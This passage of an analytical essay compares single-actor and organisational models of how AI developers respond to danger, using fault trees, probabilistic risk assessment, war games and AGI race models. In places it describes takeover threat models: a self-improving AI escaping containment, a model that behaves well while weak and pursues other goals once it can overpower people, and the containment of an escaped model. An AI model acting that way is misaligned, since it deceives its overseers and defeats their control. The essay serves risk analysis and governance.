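The results also depend on who draws the control structure. An official diagram may show the release committee giving orders to the product team but omit the investor who phones the chief executive before the meeting. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so managers with a long list of possible failures may not know which to fix first. Mylius suggests concentrating on the worst losses and argues that judgement may be the best available guide to unprecedented accidents.

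### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts with a disaster and works backwards. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath, then does the same for each of those events. An *AND gate* means that all the events below it must happen, while an *OR gate* means that one is enough. If two independent events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of passing an AND gate is *a* × *b*, and the chance of passing an OR gate is

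1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

If two events are independent and each has a 10% chance, the probability is 1% for an AND gate and 19% for an OR gate. If a single cause, such as production pressure, always produces both events together, the probability is 10% for either gate. Ignoring a shared cause can therefore make an estimate too low for an AND gate and too high for an OR gate.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. People build an AI that can repeatedly improve itself until it is much more intelligent than humans in every respect, and it then uses its power to cause a global catastrophe. They call the model ASI-PATH. For the disaster to happen, six conditions must all hold:

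- such an AI is possible;
- somebody builds the AI that starts the process;
- people fail to contain it;
- their attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not adopt safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum's model places developers' mistakes mainly under the attempts to give the AI safe goals. Any one of five things can make an approach to safety fail: the developers don't attempt it, they rely on a mistaken theory, they carry out a sound theory badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. The model also includes review boards, which could stop risky projects or require developers to contain their AI. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that a board might misjudge a project or never learn that it exists.

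The box marked "no attempt" could cover many of the failures in this field. Executives might never have learned that a safety measure was necessary, or they might have known and decided to risk going without it. Two teams might each have thought the other was responsible. These failures need different remedies, so an analyst has to split the box by cause before recommending one.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought proper estimates would take much more research. They were also unsure about some of the gates. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself, but did not know whether one would be enough or all four would be necessary. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing and one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a 6% chance (0.5⁴). If all four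 are necessary, the chance of failure is 94%. Better estimates for the individual measures would do little to resolve this uncertainty.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment* quantifies fault trees and the sequences of events that might follow a fault. Engineers in the nuclear industry use it to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged and to find which safeguards most affect that estimate.

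An organisation's estimates can reflect its own failures. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on *Challenger*, Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. The shuttle's eventual loss rate, about one in 68 flights, was close to the engineers' figure.

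The method can include organisational causes when there is enough evidence. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles for NASA. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for roughly 85% of the risk from tile failure, so NASA could concentrate its inspections on those tiles. They also looked at how the work was managed, and found that time pressure could lead technicians to take shortcuts that weakened the bond between a tile and the shuttle. They had records from dozens of flights, each with more than 20,000 tiles, whereas AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes or near misses.

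Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version of the method that needs less precision. Assessors put each risk into broad bands of likelihood and severity, which may differ by a factor of ten, instead of choosing exact figures. They trace how a feature of the AI system could harm society, and record their evidence and assumptions at each step. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for developers or regulators.

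Assessors look for risks that people might otherwise overlook by working through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this breadth over a detailed study of a few dangers.

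None of these four headings covers the developer's own decisions. An assessor could add a step in which the safety team's warning fails to reach the chief executive, but would have to think of it unprompted. Omitting such a step could matter even when the bands are broad. If the developer stops 21% of dangers rather than 90%, nearly eight times as many get through (79% rather than 10%), which could move the estimate into the next band.

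Writing assumptions down is a considerable advantage because colleagues can then check them. If an assessor writes "the company will stop the test within an hour of an alarm", colleagues can compare it with what happened after earlier alarms. Nobody can correct the same assumption if it stays hidden inside an overall figure.

### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games let analysts watch people make decisions instead of assuming what they would do. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, created by Shahar Avin at the University of Cambridge and other researchers. Teams play governments and technology companies. They choose which research to fund, make policy and negotiate, while facilitators decide the outcomes, partly with dice. The technology improves during the game, and teams may eventually build AI powerful enough to transform the world.

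*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams often made the simulated world less stable, and good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered because a team could lose its lead if another stole its technology. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game dramatically.

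These findings show which problems players repeatedly ran into, but not how often those problems would occur in reality. The designers wrote the rules, and the facilitators judged the results. The players also knew they were playing a game about the dangers of AI, which may have made them more careful or more willing to experiment.

The game captures rivalry between organisations much better than failures within them. The few players on a team usually hear the same news at the same time and can change their company's plans in one conversation, so each team is fairly close to a single actor, even if its members argue. In a real company, a tester may need a week to reach an executive, and a department may carry out an order badly or ignore it. RAND's exercises with stand-ins for presidential advisers have a similar limit, because they concentrate on the people at the top.

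A game could include more of this. The facilitator could give one player a warning and let her send only two sentences about it to the team's leader, who would also have a dozen other messages to read. Another player could win points for launching on time. If the same warning stopped a launch in most games with open discussion but in few games with these restrictions, the designers would have some evidence that the restrictions make warnings less effective.

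### From a danger sign to a response in time

A calculation shows how much the assumption about an organisation's response can matter. Suppose a developer's model shows signs of serious danger, and five steps must succeed for the company to prevent harm. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
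|---|---|---|
| A person or monitor detects the sign | 0.9 | 90% |
| Staff recognise what it means | 0.7 | 63% |
| Somebody escalates it | 0.6 | 38% |
| Leaders decide to act | 0.7 | 26% |
| The action comes in time | 0.8 | 21% |

The whole response succeeds with a probability of

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.21,

or about 21%. An analyst who assumed that detection always leads to effective action would have put it at 90%.

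The two models also imply different priorities for improvement. Suppose a better monitor raises the chance of detection from 90% to 99%. In the single-actor model, this removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. In the five-step model, it raises the chance of success only from 21% to 23%. Increasing the chance of escalation from 60% to 90% would raise the chance of success to 32%. A company with good monitors may therefore gain more from an escalation rule than from another monitor.

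A single-actor model that treats decisions as immediate would also miss the effect of delays inside an organisation. If a warning passes through four offices that each take two days to deal with it, the company can act on the eighth day, which is soon enough for a danger that becomes irreversible after ten. If a more capable AI system shortens the available time to five days, the same offices will be too late, even though nobody has become less competent.

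Repeated warnings improve the odds. If three signs appear and each has an independent 21% chance of producing a response in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.21)³ = 0.51,

or about 51%. But warnings about the same model are seldom independent. Suppose that staff either understand all three signs or misread all three, with a 70% chance of understanding them, while the other steps remain independent. The chance of success falls only slightly, to 46%, because each warning still has a separate chance of getting through the other steps.

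A mistaken belief does much more damage when the whole company shares it. If everyone thinks that agents leaving each other notes is harmless, the tester will see no danger, her manager will see no reason to escalate the matter, and the executives will see no reason to stop work. Suppose that recognition, escalation and the decision to act therefore succeed or fail together across all three warnings. Their combined chance of success is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.294. Detection and timely action remain independent for each warning, with a combined chance of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The response then succeeds with a probability of

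0.294 × (1 − 0.28³) = 0.29,

or about 29%. The extra warnings have added eight percentage points instead of 30. As with safeguards that share a weakness, adding more of them helps much less than it appears to. The company would do better to show some of the evidence to outsiders who do not share its beliefs.

Including organisations in a model can reveal paths to catastrophe that start with a safety measure, such as the patrolling bomber that could have caused a false alarm at Thule. But organisational friction can also reduce risk. A developer whose teams fight over computing power may take longer to build a dangerous model, so an analyst who assumes slow safety decisions should not automatically assume fast research.

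The probabilities are mostly based on judgement. Adding 0.1 to each of the five figures in the table raises the chance of success to 40%, while subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 10%. Few experts could estimate any of these figures to within 0.1. The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting what a particular company will do.

Companies could replace some of the guesses in risk estimates with evidence from drills, but they would need many drills. If staff escalated 12 of 20 realistic test warnings, the true escalation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Staff might also behave differently in a real emergency, when stopping work would delay a launch.

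Analysts can also count the same failure twice. Someone who estimates a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may already have allowed for ignored warnings and poor committee decisions, in which case raising the figure to account for organisational failure would overstate the risk. Checking for this requires knowing what response from developers and governments the estimate assumes, which many published estimates do not specify.

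## When treating an organisation as one actor is good enough

Modelling an organisation step by step takes more work than treating it as one actor, and the extra probabilities are mostly guesses. The work is worthwhile only if it changes a forecast or a decision. The argument that it often will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a company or government does about a danger depends on steps that pass between its units.
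2. Those steps sometimes fail in ways that no leader chose.
3. The failures are regular enough that knowing about them improves a forecast.
4. An analysis that treats the organisation as a single actor therefore misjudges the risk.

The conclusion also depends on the failures being large enough to matter, since a slightly better forecast may not change any decision. Critics have challenged all three premises, mostly in debates about American foreign policy. Further objections arise from some features of AI.

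### Leaders who choose their subordinates

An analyst can treat an organisation as one actor if its leaders control the units beneath them. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that Allison had obscured how much control an American president has. The president appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice he hears. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, even though being attorney general didn't entitle Robert to a part in the decision. Kennedy also ruled out a purely diplomatic response at the start, and later overruled his advisers when they wanted to bomb an anti-aircraft site.

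A chief executive has similar powers over an AI developer. If she appoints only people who favour early launches, an analyst could predict the result of a launch meeting from her preferences alone.

But Krasner conceded that presidents have much less control over how people carry out their orders. Kennedy told the navy to move its blockade closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to decide, and Allison suggests that the ships did not move promptly. The navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president and his advisers knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels. Krasner concluded that the crisis had been even riskier than Kennedy realised. His argument is therefore stronger for deliberate choices, such as whether to launch a model, than for tasks such as containing one that has escaped.

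Krasner also thought the theory dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse. Some writers had blamed the Vietnam War on a bureaucracy that no president could control, and he observed that leaders may prefer to look "ineffectual rather than evil". An AI company has the same incentive after an accident.

However, a leader can be responsible for a failure without having chosen it. A shipowner who never pays for inspections is responsible when a leak sinks the ship, because he chose to sail without knowing its condition. Executives decide how much monitoring to pay for and whether staff have a rule for escalating warnings. Krasner attributed confused government action to leaders who had failed to assert control. An organisational explanation can support this kind of blame by identifying which safeguard was missing and who could have provided it.

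### Whether the failures are predictable

Allison expected the posts people held to predict their opinions. The political scientist David Welch reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found that posts were a poor predictor. Hoyt (2000) counts Welch's article among several high-profile critiques of the bureaucratic politics model. Krasner had already noticed that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took a much less warlike position than the armed forces he ran. In 1966 and 1967 McNamara argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military.

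*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Edward Rhodes, 1994) used the US Navy to test the idea that people's roles and careers within an organisation explain what they support. It found that the background of the navy's leader did little to explain how the navy divided its money, although one might expect a former submariner to favour submarines and a former pilot to favour aircraft carriers. Ilya Sutskever's role at OpenAI also fails to explain his reversal in November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and within days signed the letter demanding his return, while holding the same job.

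These findings give good reason to distrust forecasts such as "the head of safety will oppose the launch", but less reason to distrust forecasts about what people know. A tester's job determines which results she sees, whatever she thinks of them, and a launch checklist determines which results can stop a launch. Anyone who had read OpenAI's checklist in early 2025 could have predicted that no test would block a model's launch for flattering its users.

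Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, made a more basic criticism, that it is often unclear what Allison's models assume. They proposed sorting models of decisions by four features:

- whether there is one decision-maker or several;
- if there are several, whether their goals are the same or conflict;
- whether they reason perfectly;
- whether they have complete information.

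Allison's organisational process and bureaucratic politics models can both involve several imperfect reasoners with conflicting goals and incomplete information. If they do, a successful prediction may not show which of the two is right.

Disagreements over goals and disagreements over beliefs need different remedies. Suppose the heads of safety and product disagree about a launch. If they want the same thing but read a test result differently, another test may settle the disagreement. If the head of product understands the danger but cares more about the launch date, another test won't help, and the head of safety needs more power. An analyst who describes both cases as bargaining could recommend the wrong remedy.

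Bendor and Hammond also doubted that simple routines produce predictable behaviour. As an example, they took a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly applied the rule

next *x* = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the results never settle down. A large organisation has many rules, some of which conflict, so an outsider who knows them all may still not know which one staff will apply.

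This limits how precise a forecast can be, but many useful forecasts are not precise. It would be enough for a safety planner to know that staff escalate about half of all ambiguous alarms, without knowing what the company will do on a particular day. A series of drills could measure that rate.

Bendor and Hammond's last point is that organisations can process information better than any of their members, because specialists work on different parts of a problem at once and notice things that people from other professions would miss. The procedures Allison described look clumsy partly because he compared them with a perfect reasoner. It is fairer to compare OpenAI in June 2026 with a better-organised company than with one person who knew everything its staff knew. That person would probably have stopped the hacking tests, but no one person could have followed them all.

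### Ignored memos and hindsight

After almost any disaster, investigators can find a memo that predicted it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and told another group none. People who had heard an ending judged it more likely than people who had not, and knowing the ending changed which facts they thought relevant. An investigator who knows that a model escaped will find the one memo about escape more striking than its first readers did.

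Suppose a company runs 200 projects and four end in serious accidents. Investigators find an ignored warning in all four, but 147 of the 196 safe projects had one too. Knowing that a project has an ignored warning would then raise its estimated chance of an accident only from 2% to 2.6% (4 out of 151), so ignored warnings would be almost useless for forecasting accidents.

A specific warning is much harder to reinterpret after an accident than a vague email about weak security. Before the *Challenger* launch, for example, engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. In hindsight, people may exaggerate how persuasive the engineers were, but the engineers did make that recommendation.

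Developers could collect better evidence by logging every warning, along with the action its author wants and how dangerous the author thinks the problem is. Later, reviewers who do not know what happened could judge which warnings deserved a response. If they picked the same warnings as the accident reports, hindsight would be a less convincing explanation for why those warnings stand out.

### Competition between perfectly run developers

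Competition may explain an organisation's dangerous behaviour even if nothing inside the organisation has failed. The best AI research that treats each organisation as one actor studies this possibility with formal models of a race to build AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, treat each company as one actor that divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same resources are spread across more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

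In markets with more than a certain number of companies, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 30 by winning safely. If it stays out, there is a 20% chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe, so its expected loss is 20. If it joins, the risk rises to 25% and it has a one in three chance of winning. Its expected result is then

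⅓ × 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 100 = −17.5.

The company therefore joins, although even certain victory would have a negative value for it (0.75 × 30 − 25 = −2.5). Executives who warn about AI while building it may be responding sensibly to this situation.

In the model, giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, because they can put more into both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. The model also implies that a company that can credibly commit to going slower may persuade its rivals to slow down too.

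*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a similar model for two countries, each of which chooses a normal or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The countries are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the other wins with a probability *x* of less than one half.

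If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it also brings the cost *c*. Accelerating is worthwhile if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* anyway, so accelerating is always better. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, the left side of the inequality is 24, and a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

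| Its own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 74 | 44 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, each country gains by accelerating whether or not its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When *c* is 40, a country wants to accelerate only if its rival does. Both can then keep to the normal pace if each trusts the other to do so, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways of verifying what a rival is doing.

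They also consider countries that earn smaller returns from AI in each round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the return when both keep to the normal pace, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country commits to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

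Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. With *c* at 10, the normal pace must yield about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50%.

Other researchers disagree about the basic structure of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rational players race however large the catastrophe might be, because its harm cancels out when they compare racing with waiting. In RAND's model, this happens only when the rival is already accelerating. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim that racing is the best strategy whatever the rival does. They argue that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think and that it makes rivals more likely to race.

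*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of competition between three developers. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring them all to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would cut the risk only to about 54%. If only one developer held back, its rivals would slow down less than they would under a common rule, and most of the danger would remain.

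The 18 months and the 75% are scenario inputs from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers in the model would choose to race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore be used to compare policies, but it cannot show that competition makes real companies hurry.

Together, these models make a strong case that well-run companies could still take terrible risks. They explain Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause at least as well as any account of its internal workings. But competition cannot explain every failure. No competitor pushed Britain into planning for the wrong pandemic, and OpenAI gained no competitive advantage in 2026 from its incident-response leaders not knowing about its agents' message board.

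The models also depend on information that organisations supply. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range missiles than the army or navy expected. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. In RAND's model, a government whose testers know that *c* is 40 but whose leader believes it is 10 will accelerate when it could have cooperated. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceptions, but acknowledge that different perceptions could change the result.

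### If alignment is too hard for anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even a careful developer would fail. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, and cannot directly specify the goals that result. A model may behave well while it is weak and pursue other goals once it can overpower people, when it is too late to correct the mistake. On this view, better escalation rules would make little difference.

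The argument is logically sound if alignment really is that hard. Let *h* be the chance that even a perfectly run developer would fail, and *f* the chance of a fatal organisational failure if alignment is feasible. The total chance of catastrophe is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *f*.

If *f* is 20% and *h* is 10%, the total is 28%, and perfect organisation would cut it to 10%. If *h* is 95% instead, the total is 96%, and perfect organisation would cut it by only one percentage point. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view should therefore spend little effort on making developers better organised, unless doing so would help them recognise that they should stop.

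Even then, organisations would matter for the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building such systems. Inspectors would have to notice a hidden training run, their governments would have to believe them, and officials would have to shut the run down in time. A ban could fail at any of those steps even if every leader sincerely supported it.

### Developers under one person's control

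Some AI developers are closer to a single actor than any government is. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors cannot fire him as OpenAI's fired Altman. Bendor and Hammond note that a president may have to bargain with subordinates who have allies in Congress. A founder with voting control faces fewer such rivals, although researchers can still threaten to leave.

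But a founder's attention is limited. Bendor and Hammond cite a study which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference. An analyst could therefore treat the company as a single actor on issues the founder follows closely, such as a major launch, and examine its internal workings on other issues, which probably include the settings of a test environment.

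A leader with firm control can still lack accurate information. Khrushchev could order missiles to Cuba, but he apparently never learned that his officers thought the palm trees would not hide them. A powerful founder may hear bad news less often than a weak one, because employees have more to lose by annoying him. In that case, the company will act like one badly informed person.

### Conditions for choosing a model

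Four conditions help an analyst decide which model to use.

**Time available.** Leaders who have months can question their advice, correct a misunderstanding and replace people who ignore instructions. In a short crisis they may have to accept whatever their departments have prepared. In October 1962 the US Air Force had classified the Soviet missiles as mobile and would not guarantee that a limited air strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts did not find that the missiles weren't mobile until the week after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

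The more units that must act, the less likely they are to all do their parts correctly. If each unit succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, two units will both succeed about 90% of the time, and ten will all succeed about 60% of the time.

Treating an organisation as one actor works best when one person can make the decision and has the staff, money and legal power to carry it out. It works badly when several people can delay the action or nobody knows who is in charge.

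Staff who have handled a kind of event many times will usually do roughly what their leader expects, but a new kind of event is more likely to trigger the wrong routine, or none.

| Condition | Pricing decision | Race over years | Containment failure over hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Weeks, with chances to change the price again | Years, with chances to change course | Hours, so a delay can decide the outcome |
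| Units that must act | One or two | Many, but a few leaders set the overall pace | Several, some of them in other organisations |
| Authority | One executive | Chief executives and heads of government | Divided among on-call staff, managers, outside companies and officials |
| Novelty | Low | Moderate | High |
| Model to start with | Single actor | Single actor, with checks on what the leaders believe | Organisational |

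If a competitor cuts its prices by 20%, an analyst can use a developer's costs and the number of customers it might lose to estimate how it will respond. The developer's finance team may use old sales figures, but the mistake will show up in the accounts and the company can correct it, so studying the team's meetings would add little to the forecast.

A containment failure is nearly the opposite. The company, its customers and the government may all want to stop an escaped model, so their goals are almost no help in predicting whether they will succeed. That depends more on who receives the alarm at three in the morning, whether that person can cut off the model's access, and how long a cloud computing company takes to answer. But if five people in one room can shut down the only copy, they may act as a single person would.

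Analysing a race that lasts several years requires both race models and organisational models, because the race includes many events that last only hours. Race models can estimate how fast developers will work, and organisational models can estimate how often that work will go wrong. Suppose a developer runs 50 dangerous tests a year, each with a 0.1% chance of an escape that nobody contains. The chance of at least one such escape that year is about 5%. If competition pushes the developer to run 100 tests, the chance rises to nearly 10%. A better emergency procedure that halved the risk of each test would bring it back to about 5%, so the faster pace would cancel the procedure's benefit.
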